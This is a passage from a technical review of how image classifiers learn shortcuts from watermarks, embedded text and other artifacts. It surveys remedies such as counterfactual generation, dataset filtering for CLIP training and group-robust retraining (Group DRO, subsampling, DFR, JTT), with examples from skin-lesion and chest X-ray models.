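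The second detector had an error rate of 0.7% when the fakes in the test set had watermarks, but 75% when the genuine recordings had them instead. In the latter case, the detector trained on clean recordings had an error rate of 16%. At its normal threshold, the second detector classified 58% of the watermarked genuine recordings as fake. A commercial detector had a milder form of the problem. Adding the same watermark to 100 genuine recordings raised the share it classified as fake from 4% to 13%, and the vendor confirmed that the detector's training data contained many watermarked fakes.

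To repair their detector, Müller and Debus retrained it on the clean training set plus a copy in which every recording, genuine or fake, had the watermark, so that half of each class was watermarked. The error rate on recordings without watermarks fell from 31.2% to 14.4%, close to the 13.8% of the detector trained only on clean data. Adding a watermark to genuine speech now changed the false alarm rate by less than one percentage point.

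This was an unusually favourable case for pasting. Müller and Debus had a clean version of every recording, and the same program added the watermark to both classes, so the marks on genuine and fake speech were of the same kind. With photographs from the web, there is often no clean original, and a pasted mark may look slightly different from a real one. A network that can distinguish the two could learn to keep using real marks and ignore only the pasted ones. Pasting the mark onto images of the affected class as well would not remove that risk, because the real marks would still appear in only one class.

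### Generating counterexamples

Some cues, such as the colours of a laboratory's stain or the view of an X-ray, cannot be cut out and pasted. A generative model can still produce a version of the image, called a counterfactual, in which the cue changes but the diagnosis does not. This method assumes that the model can change the cue without altering the core feature, and faulty edits can themselves do harm. It also usually takes the most resources of the four choices, because it requires a good generator for that type of image.

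*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) reports a test on chest X-rays in which the view correlated with effusion, a build-up of fluid. Adding counterfactuals to the training set made the classifier rely less on the view without making it worse at recognising effusion. The test images came from a different generator than the training images. Otherwise, a classifier could have appeared robust merely because it had learned patterns specific to one generator.

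Mixing generated and real images can create a new shortcut. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) proves this for the usual case of a biased dataset. Suppose most waterbirds in the real photographs are on water and most landbirds are on land. Generating landbirds on water and waterbirds on land can balance the set, so that the background alone no longer predicts the type of bird. But the background still predicts it when combined with whether the image is real or generated, because a real image with water usually shows a waterbird, while a generated one usually shows a landbird. Adding more generated images can't fix this, because the real images keep their original correlation. The problem matters only if the network can tell generated images from real ones, but image generators often leave traces that let it do so.

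Qraitem and colleagues avoid mixing real and generated images by training in two stages, first on a balanced set of generated images and then on the real ones. On face images in which age predicted gender 95% of the time, this did over 10% better than either of two ways of mixing the data. The network can relearn the original shortcut in the second stage, so they recommend combining that stage with a method that gives more weight to rare groups.

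### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Those methods require someone to name the cue in advance. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses the classifier itself to find it. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the following loop:

1. Take a training image x with label y, and choose a different class as the target.
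2. Use a generative model to change x as little as possible until the classifier predicts the target class.
3. Show both versions to a "teacher", which can be a person or a trusted model. The teacher decides whether the core feature has really changed.
4. If it has not, add the new image to the training set with the original label y.
5. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged set, and repeat.

For example, a classifier may have learned to recognise smiles by a copyright tag in the corner. To turn a "serious" face into a "smiling" one, the generator only has to change the tag. The teacher sees that the mouth is the same, so the image is added to the training set labelled "serious", with the tag that normally accompanies smiles. Once the classifier relies on the mouth, the generator has to change the mouth to get a different answer. The paper's text also describes adding images in which the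 core feature did change, labelled with the target class, but its pseudocode omits them.

The loop needs a stopping rule. Ordinary validation accuracy would favor classifiers that use the shortcut, so Bender and colleagues instead make counterfactuals from validation images and measure the share in which the teacher agrees that the core feature changed. They keep the version of the classifier with the highest share.

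They compared CFKD with two group-based repairs. Group DRO gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, and deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on balanced groups. The figures are percent accuracy averaged over the four groups. In the first four rows, each method had 1,000 images in which the cue and the label were very strongly correlated.

| Task and misleading cue | Before repair | Group DRO | DFR | CFKD |
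|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; copyright tag | 51.3 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 78.7 |
| Type of ovarian follicle; follicle size | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 83.9 |

CFKD did better than both group-based methods on every task, and its lead was largest where the small groups offered little to learn from. Reweighting can only reuse the few existing images of serious faces with a strong tag, whereas CFKD adds new ones. CFKD also worked when the correlation was perfect, which left those groups empty and made DFR impossible to apply. On the tissue images, a method that penalises reliance on an artifact direction scored 81.3%, slightly better than CFKD.

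However, the comparison was not entirely even. Bender and colleagues point out that the other methods had perfect group labels, which CFKD does not need. But in most of the experiments, CFKD's teacher was a second classifier trained on a larger dataset without the artificial correlation. Someone with such a classifier could often use it instead of repairing the faulty one. A human teacher also improved the classifier, but Bender and colleagues tested this only on the simple squares, with a weaker correlation. The quality of the teacher's answers matters a great deal, since a teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to guessing.

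The choice of generator matters as much. Accuracy on the tissue images reached 78.7% with the generator that Bender and colleagues chose, but stayed at 55.3% or fell below it with three older ones. CFKD's advantage over last-layer retraining (DFR) was also smaller when they started from a large network pretrained on tissue images. With only a linear classifier on top of that network, CFKD raised accuracy from 70.6% to 75.2%, and DFR raised it to 73.6%. Delzer and Bender later found CFKD the most consistently effective of the five methods they compared, but both had worked on CFKD, so this is not independent confirmation.

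## Filtering watermarked and text-covered images from web-scale datasets

Most ways of editing training images need someone to label, mask or at least look at the affected images. That is feasible for 30,000 photographs of skin lesions, but models such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, started from about 50 billion web images, each with the short description its page supplies. They used an existing CLIP model to score how well each image matched its description, and dropped about 90% of the pairs. The remaining 5.85 billion form the public dataset LAION-5B. A person looking at one image per second would need 185 years without a break to see them all. Filters at this scale therefore have to be automatic, and people check only small samples of the kept and dropped images.

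### How a caption turns text into a shortcut

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. One network turns an image into a vector x, and another turns a caption into a vector y, both of length 1. For a batch of B pairs, training minimises

−(1/B) · Σ_i log [ exp(x_i·y_i / T) / Σ_j exp(x_i·y_j / T) ]

plus the same expression with images and captions swapped. The number T controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss is small when each image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with captions such as "a photo of a goose" and picks the closest.

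The caption takes the place of the class label. If the caption of a book cover is the book's title, the network can lower the loss by reading the title in the image, without learning what a book looks like.

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion images from the English part of LAION-5B. They found text in 55% of the images, and 61% of those images had captions that shared at least one word with the text. About 30% of all caption words also appeared in the image, counting near matches to allow for recognition errors.

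The CLIP filter probably made this duplication more common. English pairs needed a score of at least 0.28 to enter the dataset. When Lin and colleagues painted over all the text in images that contained it, the average score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over random areas of similar shape lowered it only to 0.326. Some pairs must therefore have passed the filter because of the text in their images.

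They also trained small CLIP models on different sets of 3 million image-caption pairs. A ResNet-50 version scored 20.4% on ImageNet after training on random pairs, 22.8% on images without text and 7.1% on images with text. But text did little harm when the caption did not repeat it. A model trained only on images whose text did not appear in their captions scored 19.3%. When every caption word appeared in the image, the score was 1.2%, although those captions were probably also shorter.

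Captions seldom repeat the text of a watermark, so a filter that looks for image text repeated in the caption may miss a watermark that works as a shortcut. The carton watermark, for example, appears mostly on pictures of cartons, so a network can connect its look with the word "carton" without reading it. A watermark that appears on all kinds of pictures, such as a stock-photo agency's name, carries no information about the caption.

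### LAION's watermark scores

LAION left watermarked images in its LAION-5B dataset but released a score from 0 to 1 for each image, estimating the probability of a watermark, so that users could choose their own cut-off. In *LAION-5B*, a blog post announcing the dataset, Beaumont (2022) says the team trained the watermark detector on 45,222 watermarked and 44,778 clean images. Most of the watermarked images came from searching an earlier dataset for phrases such as "cat watermark". The clean images included slides and memes, so that the detector could learn to tell ordinary text from a watermark.

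People also disagreed about whether small transparent text at the bottom of a picture counted as a watermark, so the team chose the final detector by joint judgement. With a cut-off of 0.8, the detector flagged 6.1% of images with English captions and 5.6% of those with captions in other languages.

The scores detected watermarks poorly. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, labelled 1,308 random LAION-5B images by hand and found watermarks on 176 of them, or 13.5%. With a cut-off of 0.5, the scores flagged 51% of the watermarked images, and only 34% of all flagged images had a watermark. These rates imply that the scores flagged 264 images, 90 of them correctly. Dropping all 264 would remove a fifth of the data and lower the watermarked share only to 8.2%.

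Newer detectors have similar trouble. Lee and colleagues tested one that caught 96% of watermarks on a standard benchmark, with 97% of its flags correct. On 955 images from another web collection, it caught 52%, with 43% of its flags correct. Flags are less often correct where watermarks are rarer, but rarity does not explain why the detector missed about half of them. Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, caught 74%, with 41% of its flags correct. The detectors tended to flag any image with text in it.

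### Dropping images with text

A blunter filter drops every image in which a program detects text. In *Less is More*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this filter to 1.1 billion image-text pairs, which left 0.7 billion, and trained CLIP for the same number of steps on each set. ImageNet accuracy was 68.7% with the full set and 70.8% with the filtered set, whereas a random 0.7 billion pairs gave 68.2%.

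They then wrote a wrong class name on every ImageNet validation image, usually the name of a class that CLIP often confuses with the correct one. The unfiltered model classified 35.7% of these images correctly. The filtered model classified 68.8% correctly, only two points below its accuracy on clean images. Blurring the text in training images helped much less than removing those images.

This is good evidence that filtering can remove a shortcut. Filtering worked better here than in the skin-lesion experiment, probably because Cao and colleagues trained the whole network, not just a linear classifier, on filtered data. A network that has hardly seen any text cannot connect the letters of "goose" with the caption "goose". But the test measures reading, and a network can recognise a watermark without reading it.

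### T-MARS

Dropping all images with text also discards many useful pictures. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, propose dropping only those that match their caption mainly because of the text:

1. Detect the areas of the image that contain text, without reading it.
2. Fill each area with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
3. Use an existing CLIP model to compute the cosine similarity between the masked image and the original caption.
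4. Drop the half of the pairs with the lowest similarity, or all pairs below a fixed threshold.
5. Train on the original, unmasked versions of the remaining images.

The filter drops a book cover because the image no longer matches its title once the title is masked. It probably keeps a photograph of a wine bottle with "vintage" on the label, because the image still matches the caption "vintage wine" after masking.

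Maini and colleagues sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand and checked which ones T-MARS kept. They compared it with an older filter that reads the text in each image and drops the image if five characters in a row match the caption.

| What matches the caption | Share of pairs | Kept by text matching | Kept by T-MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture; the image has no text | 46.7% | 99% | 67% |
| The picture; the image also has unrelated text | 9.8% | 89% | 71% |
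| Both the picture and the text | 19.1% | 22% | 48% |
| Only the text | 20.7% | 8% | 7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% | 100% | 29% |

T-MARS did well on DataComp (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for choosing training data. The benchmark supplies a pool of up to 12.8 billion image-text pairs and fixes the training code and the amount of computation, so entrants compete only on which pairs to use. They are scored on how well the resulting model performs on 38 test sets. With a pool of 128 million pairs, ImageNet accuracy was 17.6% without filtering, 27.3% with a filter based on CLIP scores, 29.4% with text matching and 33.0% with T-MARS, which kept 25 million pairs. At the largest scale, the best filter in the DataComp paper kept 1.4 billion of the 12.8 billion pairs and raised accuracy from 72.3% to 79.2%.

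Higher accuracy does not show that a model relies less on watermarks. The DataComp tests include six altered or harder versions of ImageNet, but not ImageNet-W, on which CLIP models also lost accuracy. The table suggests that T-MARS does little about watermarks. Watermarked images belong in the second row, and T-MARS kept about as many of those as of images without text. A photograph of a carton still matches the word "carton" when its watermark is masked, so it passes the filter, and the model then trains on the version with the watermark.

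### Filters for image generators

Much of the watermark filtering in 2025 and 2026 prepares training data for image generators. *MONET* (2026), a dataset for training them, drops an image if either LAION's detector or a private one flags it. The private detector removed 2.70 million images and LAION's another 0.66 million. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) describes a filter that compares each image with phrases such as "a photo with text overlay" and "a clean photograph without watermarks", so ordinary text can also raise the watermark score. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) describes separate filters for watermarks and for images with too much text.

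Developers who want a generator to write legibly keep or add images containing text rather than filter them out. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes sorting training images by the presence and language of text and adding synthetic images of text. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set that deliberately includes posters, banners and logos. For CLIP-style training, the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists typical filters for very short captions, small or corrupted images, language, duplicates and malicious content, but none for watermarks or text in images.

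LAION built its watermark detector because generators trained on watermarked pictures produce watermarks. Schuhmann and colleagues report that one generator produced fewer of them after further training on about a million pairs from a mixture of datasets. Lowering the overall share of watermarked images makes sense for training generators. But a classifier's shortcut depends on how much more often the watermark appears with one subject than with others, and a filter can lower the overall share without changing that imbalance.

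### Rarer but just as informative

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, and 100 of them show cartons. A watermark appears on 5% of all images and 60% of the carton images. A filter catches 90% of watermarked images and wrongly drops 5% of clean ones, which is far better than filtering with LAION's scores.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 10,000 | 9,075 |
| Watermarked images | 500 (5%) | 50 (0.55%) |
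| Carton images | 100 | 44 |
| Watermarked carton images | 60 (60%) | 6 (13.6%) |

Before filtering, the watermark was 12 times as common on cartons as in the whole dataset. Afterwards it is about 25 times as common.

The filter treats every subject alike, so it multiplies the odds of a watermark (watermarked images divided by clean ones) by the same factor for each:

(1 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.105

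The odds of a watermark fall from 1.5 to 0.158 for cartons and from 0.0526 to 0.0055 for the whole dataset. Cartons have 28.5 times the overall odds both before and after filtering. The ratio of the percentages rises because it approaches the ratio of the odds as the watermark becomes rare.

The chance that a watermarked image shows a carton also stays the same, at 60 in 500 before filtering and 6 in 50 after. Filtering makes the cue rarer but not necessarily less informative. The horse-and-zebra experiment suggests that filtering may still weaken the shortcut, because the watermark appears a tenth as often in training and using it helps the network less. The size of that effect needs to be measured on a test set with the artifact inserted.

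Filtering can even make the cue more informative if the detector misses some watermarks more often than others. Suppose it catches half of the carton watermarks and 90% of the others. That leaves 30 watermarked cartons among 74 watermarked images, so the chance that a watermarked image shows a carton rises from 12% to 41%. This could happen with LAION's detector, since the team found most of its training examples with English search phrases and the carton watermark is in Chinese.

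A filter meant to remove the shortcut would have to equalize watermark rates across subjects. In the first version of the example, dropping the six remaining watermarked cartons would stop the watermark from predicting "carton", although it would then weakly predict "not a carton". Web data has no class labels, so one would have to define subjects by caption words or clusters of similar images.

### What the filters cost

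The filter in the example also removes data unevenly, dropping 9% of all images but 56% of the cartons, because cartons more often have the watermark. Text filters likewise remove more images of subjects that usually come with text. Lin and colleagues found many book covers, posters, advertisements and slides in the groups of images with the most text, and they point out that the text in a brand logo is part of the subject. Filtering can also be uneven across languages. Several of DataComp's standard filters keep only images with English captions, which removes images from many other parts of the web whether or not they have watermarks.

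Filtering out images that contain text can also make a model worse at reading. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, on different sets of 3 million image-caption pairs. Its accuracy on one set of questions about text in images was 15.4% after training on random pairs, 19.1% on images with text and 13.7% on images without. Its accuracy at finding the image that matched a caption mentioning such text fell from 56.3% with random pairs to 31.8% with text-free ones. On questions about ordinary photographs, the difference was only 0.2 points, in favour of the text-free images.

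Cao and colleagues accept this loss and suggest using a separate, smaller program to read text. That is reasonable for a bird classifier, but less so for one that must recognise packaged goods or road signs. Another option is to train on all the images and then disable the parts of CLIP that read text.

The effect of losing training data is harder to measure. Lin and colleagues also trained a full-size CLIP model on 107 million LAION pairs, after dropping all images with detected text and filtering for quality and duplicates. The model matched pictures of printed words to the same words in captions less strongly than a CLIP model trained on the 2-billion-pair English set, with an average similarity of 0.16 compared with 0.37. But it scored only 52.6% on ImageNet, while the other model scored 66.6%. Much of that gap may come from training on about a twentieth as much data, and only a comparison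 at equal dataset size would show how much comes from removing images with text.

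## Retraining with groups defined by the artifact

A filter that treats every subject alike can leave the watermark as informative as before. Retraining with groups corrects the imbalance between groups by changing how much each one counts in training, without changing the images. Most versions need artifact labels, so they suit collections of thousands of images better than web-scale ones.

As before, each group combines a class label with an artifact label. In the hypothetical radiographs, a classifier that relied only on the marker would misclassify two of the four groups, pneumonia without the marker and healthy with it. Each has only 250 images, compared with 4,750 in each of the other two, so these two groups have little influence on the average loss.

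### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, look for the network weights θ that achieve

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) · Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

where n_g is the number of training images in group g. The worst group can change from one training step to the next, so the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for every group, with all the weights adding up to 1. Each step goes as follows:

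1. Compute the current loss ℓ_g of each group on a small batch of images.
2. Multiply each q_g by exp(η · ℓ_g), where η controls how fast the group weights react.
3. Divide the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change θ slightly in the direction that lowers Σ q_g · ℓ_g.

If the classifier relies on the marker, it might have a loss of 0.1 in the two large groups and 3 in the two small ones. With equal starting weights and η = 1, one step gives these group weights:

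| Group | Loss | Old weight | exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, marker | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.026 |
| Pneumonia, no marker | 3 | 0.25 | 20.09 | 0.474 |
| Healthy, marker | 3 | 0.25 | 20.09 | 0.474 |
| Healthy, no marker | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.026 |

The two small groups now have 95% of the weight, although they contain only 5% of the images. Practical values of η are far smaller, so that one unrepresentative batch can't change the weights this much. With η = 0.1, the same step gives each large group a weight of 0.214 and each small group a weight of 0.286. If the losses stayed the same, ten such steps would have the same effect as one step with η = 1.

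A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often, without adjusting the weights. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with Group DRO on two standard test sets whose misleading cues are not artifacts. In Waterbirds, the background matches the type of bird 95% of the time. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity faces, and very few of the blond people are men. Standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. Equal sampling reached 88.0% and 83.3%, and Group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%. Equal sampling alone therefore achieved most of Group DRO's gain over standard training.

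### Why large networks need regularisation

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which 56 show a waterbird on land. A large network can memorise all 56. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, so Group DRO has almost no loss left to reduce, even though the network still misclassifies new images of waterbirds on land.

Regularisation prevents the network from fitting every training image. Sagawa and colleagues tried a penalty λ‖θ‖² on large weights, with λ a thousand to ten thousand times its usual value, and early stopping after a single pass through the data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images, in percent.

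| Regularisation | Waterbirds, standard training | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard training | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Regularisation makes standard training worse on rare groups, because a network that can't fit every image reaches the lowest average loss by getting the rare ones wrong. Under Group DRO, the rare groups have large weights, so the network has to fit them with rules that also work on new images.

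A model's accuracy on small groups still carries over to new images less well than its accuracy on large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant chosen by trial. With C = 2, this adds 0.126 to the loss of a group of 250 radiographs and 0.029 to that of a group of 4,750. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

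### Subsampling as a rival

Subsampling cuts every group down to the size of the smallest before standard training. It would keep 1,000 of the 10,000 radiographs, 250 from each group, so the marker would no longer predict the diagnosis.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found subsampling hard to beat, even though it discards training data. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. On Waterbirds, subsampling had a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% with only 224 training images, compared with 87.1% for Group DRO. On CelebA, it had 85.6%, compared with 86.9% for Group DRO. Both differences are within the variation between runs.

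Subsampling was also faster, at about 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 39, averaged over these two datasets and two text datasets. It needed little regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling and 10.3 for Group DRO. A linear classifier that fits every training example ends up with the same decision boundary whatever positive weights the examples have, so reweighting eventually has no effect, while removing examples changes the boundary. The proof covers only linear classifiers, but the deep networks in these tests behaved similarly.

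Group DRO was clearly better than subsampling on one of the text datasets, 78.0% to 68.9%. The misleading cue there, a negation word, appears in only about 7% of the examples. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that removing such a mild correlation isn't worth discarding most of the data. The same could apply to a ruler that appears in few images. Subsampling also needs the smallest group to be reasonably large, a problem in the UrbanCars test, where it left only about 80 training images.

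### Refitting only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is a form of last-layer retraining. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed it with these steps:

1. Train the whole network on all the training images with standard training. This needs no artifact labels.
2. Take a smaller set of held-out images with artifact labels, and keep the same number from each group.
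3. Compute the activations z that the final layer receives for each of these images.
4. Discard the final layer and fit a new one to the balanced set.

With two classes coded as y = +1 and y = −1, the last step minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i(w·z_i + b))) + λ · Σ |w_j|

where w holds the new layer's weights and b is an offset. The penalty sets many of the weights to exactly zero, which matters because the balanced set is small compared with the number of activations. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the layer on ten random balanced subsets and average the results.

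Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. These results are about as good as those of Group DRO, which needs an artifact label for every training image. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining on held-out images worked much better than reusing the training images. A network may have memorised the rare images it trained on, which can make its activations for them misleadingly easy to separate. Nguyen (2022) therefore splits the training set in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, training the network on one part and the final layer on the other.

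DFR assumes that standard training has already taught the network the core feature, and that only the final layer gives the shortcut too much weight. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images of birds whose background always matched their type. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with grey. A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds scored 95.5%. The first network could therefore recognise the birds almost as well as the second, even though it could have classified every training image by the background alone.

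But that network had been pretrained on ImageNet and had probably already learned a lot about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on pairs of stacked pictures. The top picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the shortcut, and the bottom picture was the core feature. When the two always matched in training, the network used only the top picture and scored 0% in the worst group. Refitting the last layer restored high accuracy if the bottom picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or a truck. When 1% of the training images broke the correlation, refitting came close to the best possible accuracy even for cars and trucks.

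The claim therefore fails when there are no counterexamples and the core feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut. It also failed for Alavi's cat-and-dog network, which reached only 19.0% after refitting. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) that a network can also discard useful features before the last layer. They fit the new classifier on activations selected from all the layers and report significant improvements on several benchmarks.

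### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no artifact labels for the training images. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the mistakes of one network to choose which images to emphasise in training another:

1. Train a network with standard training for a limited number of passes, T.
2. Collect the training images it misclassifies in an error set E.
3. Train a new network on all the images, with each image in E repeated λ times.

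T has to be small enough that the first network hasn't yet memorised the rare images. In the radiograph example, a network that uses only the marker would misclassify exactly the 500 images in the two small groups. Repeating each of those images 19 times would give every group 4,750 images.

Real error sets miss some minority-group images and include many from other groups. On Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. That was still far more than their 1.2% share of the training data, and worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 81.1%.

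Liu and colleagues still needed artifact labels for the validation images to choose T, λ and the other settings. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both lower than standard training with well-chosen settings. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation images were enough, but with half that number accuracy fell to 76.0%.

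JTT's advantage shrank when Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 85.6% for JTT and 85.5% for standard training. On CelebA, it was 75.6% for JTT and 79.7% for standard training. Standard training did much better than in the original paper, probably because they searched more settings and stopping points for it. Much of the benefit credited to JTT may therefore come from choosing settings by worst-group accuracy, which can be done with any method.

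Clustering is another way to do without artifact labels. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) clusters a trained network's activations within each class, then runs Group DRO with the clusters as groups. In a network trained on skin lesions, benign images with a coloured patch separated from those without one, even though patches were not labelled. Across four image tasks, the method cut worst-group error by 22% on average, compared with 51% for Group DRO with the true groups.

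### Coloured patches and rulers on skin images

Few of these results involve real artifacts, but Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on ISIC skin lesion images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*. In their training set, 46% of the 14,445 benign images had a coloured patch, and none of the 1,914 malignant ones did. To fill the empty group of malignant images with patches, they pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. They then refitted the last layer on 240 images, 60 from each group.

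| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Worst-group accuracy improved from 64.4% to 77.7%, but much of this gain may have little to do with patches. The original classifier was equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a pasted patch, so the pasted patches did not cause its errors on those lesions. Benign training images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one, and retraining on a balanced set makes any classifier more likely to predict "malignant". On images without patches, the average of the two class accuracies rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%.

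The refitted classifier also still responds to patches, since it does much better with a patch than without one in both classes. This may be because it can tell pasted patches, which were always on malignant lesions, from real ones, which were always on benign lesions. A balanced set with pasted patches in both classes and no real ones would remove that cue.

Le and colleagues also found that, although DFR set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, some of the remaining neurons respond to the lesion when it appears alone and to the patch when one is present. The last layer can only change how much weight such a neuron gets, so it can't keep the response to the lesion and drop the response to the patch.

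In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022), Bissoto, Barata and colleagues used seven artifacts to define groups for Group DRO: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. They trained a classifier for each artifact on a smaller annotated dataset and used it to label the 12,360 training images. They then split the data so that the artifacts would mislead the lesion classifier as much as possible. For example, the correlation between rulers and melanoma was 0.35 in the training set and −0.34 in the test set.

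They measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random melanoma a higher score than a random benign lesion. Guessing gives 0.5. Standard training reached 0.58 and Group DRO 0.68. Replacing everything around the lesion in the test images with random noise, and enlarging the lesion, raised the AUC of standard training to over 0.72 without retraining. Like the result for birds on grey backgrounds, this suggests that the network had learned a good deal about the core feature despite the shortcuts. Group DRO combined with the noise reached 0.74.

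Performance on skin images from other sources improved only where the artifacts resembled those in training. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to ignore a known set of artifacts but had not learned to prefer clinically meaningful features. When the artifacts were only weakly correlated with the diagnosis, Group DRO did worse than standard training on the ordinary test images.

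### Chest drains

A chest drain, a tube that treats pneumothorax (collapsed lung), is a borderline artifact because it is inside the patient. It causes the same problem, though, since it shows the treatment instead of the disease. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, describe how a radiologist reviewed a classifier's mistakes, noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then labelled the drains in the test set. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without one. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall AUC of 0.87 hid the weak result for untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

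The problem persists in newer models. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tests large pretrained medical models on small pneumothoraces. With the models frozen and only a linear classifier trained on top, most did well when a chest tube was present, but none did better than guessing when it was absent. Fine-tuning the whole network improved the results significantly. The frozen models' activations may lack the core feature, and last-layer retraining would then fail. But the linear classifiers may also have learned to rely on the tube, in which case a balanced training set could help.

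Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap with a linear classifier on MedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, they also split the images without pneumothorax by drain, so each AUC was computed on images that either all had drains or all lacked them. Drains can't help to tell such images apart, so the small gap is weak evidence that the classifier ignores drains.

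Their drain labels were also unreliable. People labelled the drains in pneumothorax images, and a network trained on those labels then labelled the other images. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found that three had a drain despite the label "no drain". Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but mistakes on patients without pneumothorax are not surprising, because the network was trained only on pneumothorax images.

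### Wrong labels and nearly empty groups

Even a low error rate in the artifact labels can contaminate a small group. If 2% of the labels in the radiograph example are wrong, the "pneumonia, no marker" group loses 5 of its 250 true members and gains 95 images that do have the marker, which then make up more than a quarter of the group. The classifier gets those images right by using the shortcut, so the group's average loss falls from 3 to about 2.2, and Group DRO gives the group too little weight.

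Wrong class labels have the opposite effect. If 2% of the healthy images without the marker are labeled "pneumonia", those 95 images join the same group. A classifier that reads the lungs correctly will have a high loss on them, so Group DRO increases their weight.

Researchers have only recently begun to test how mislabelled images affect this kind of retraining. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that Waterbirds contains mislabelled images, and introduces a test in which only the small groups have wrong labels, at rates of up to 60%. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small, carefully labelled set to learn a weight for each image. The method's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the held-out images had wrong class labels, because almost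 all the mislabelled images from small groups got weights near zero. The paper recommends spending a limited labelling budget on the quality of the small set.

Small groups also make it hard to choose settings. If a group had only two validation images, for example, its measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender kept the misleading correlation in their validation sets, as would happen in practice, and concluded that having so few images from the small groups makes choosing settings unreliable.

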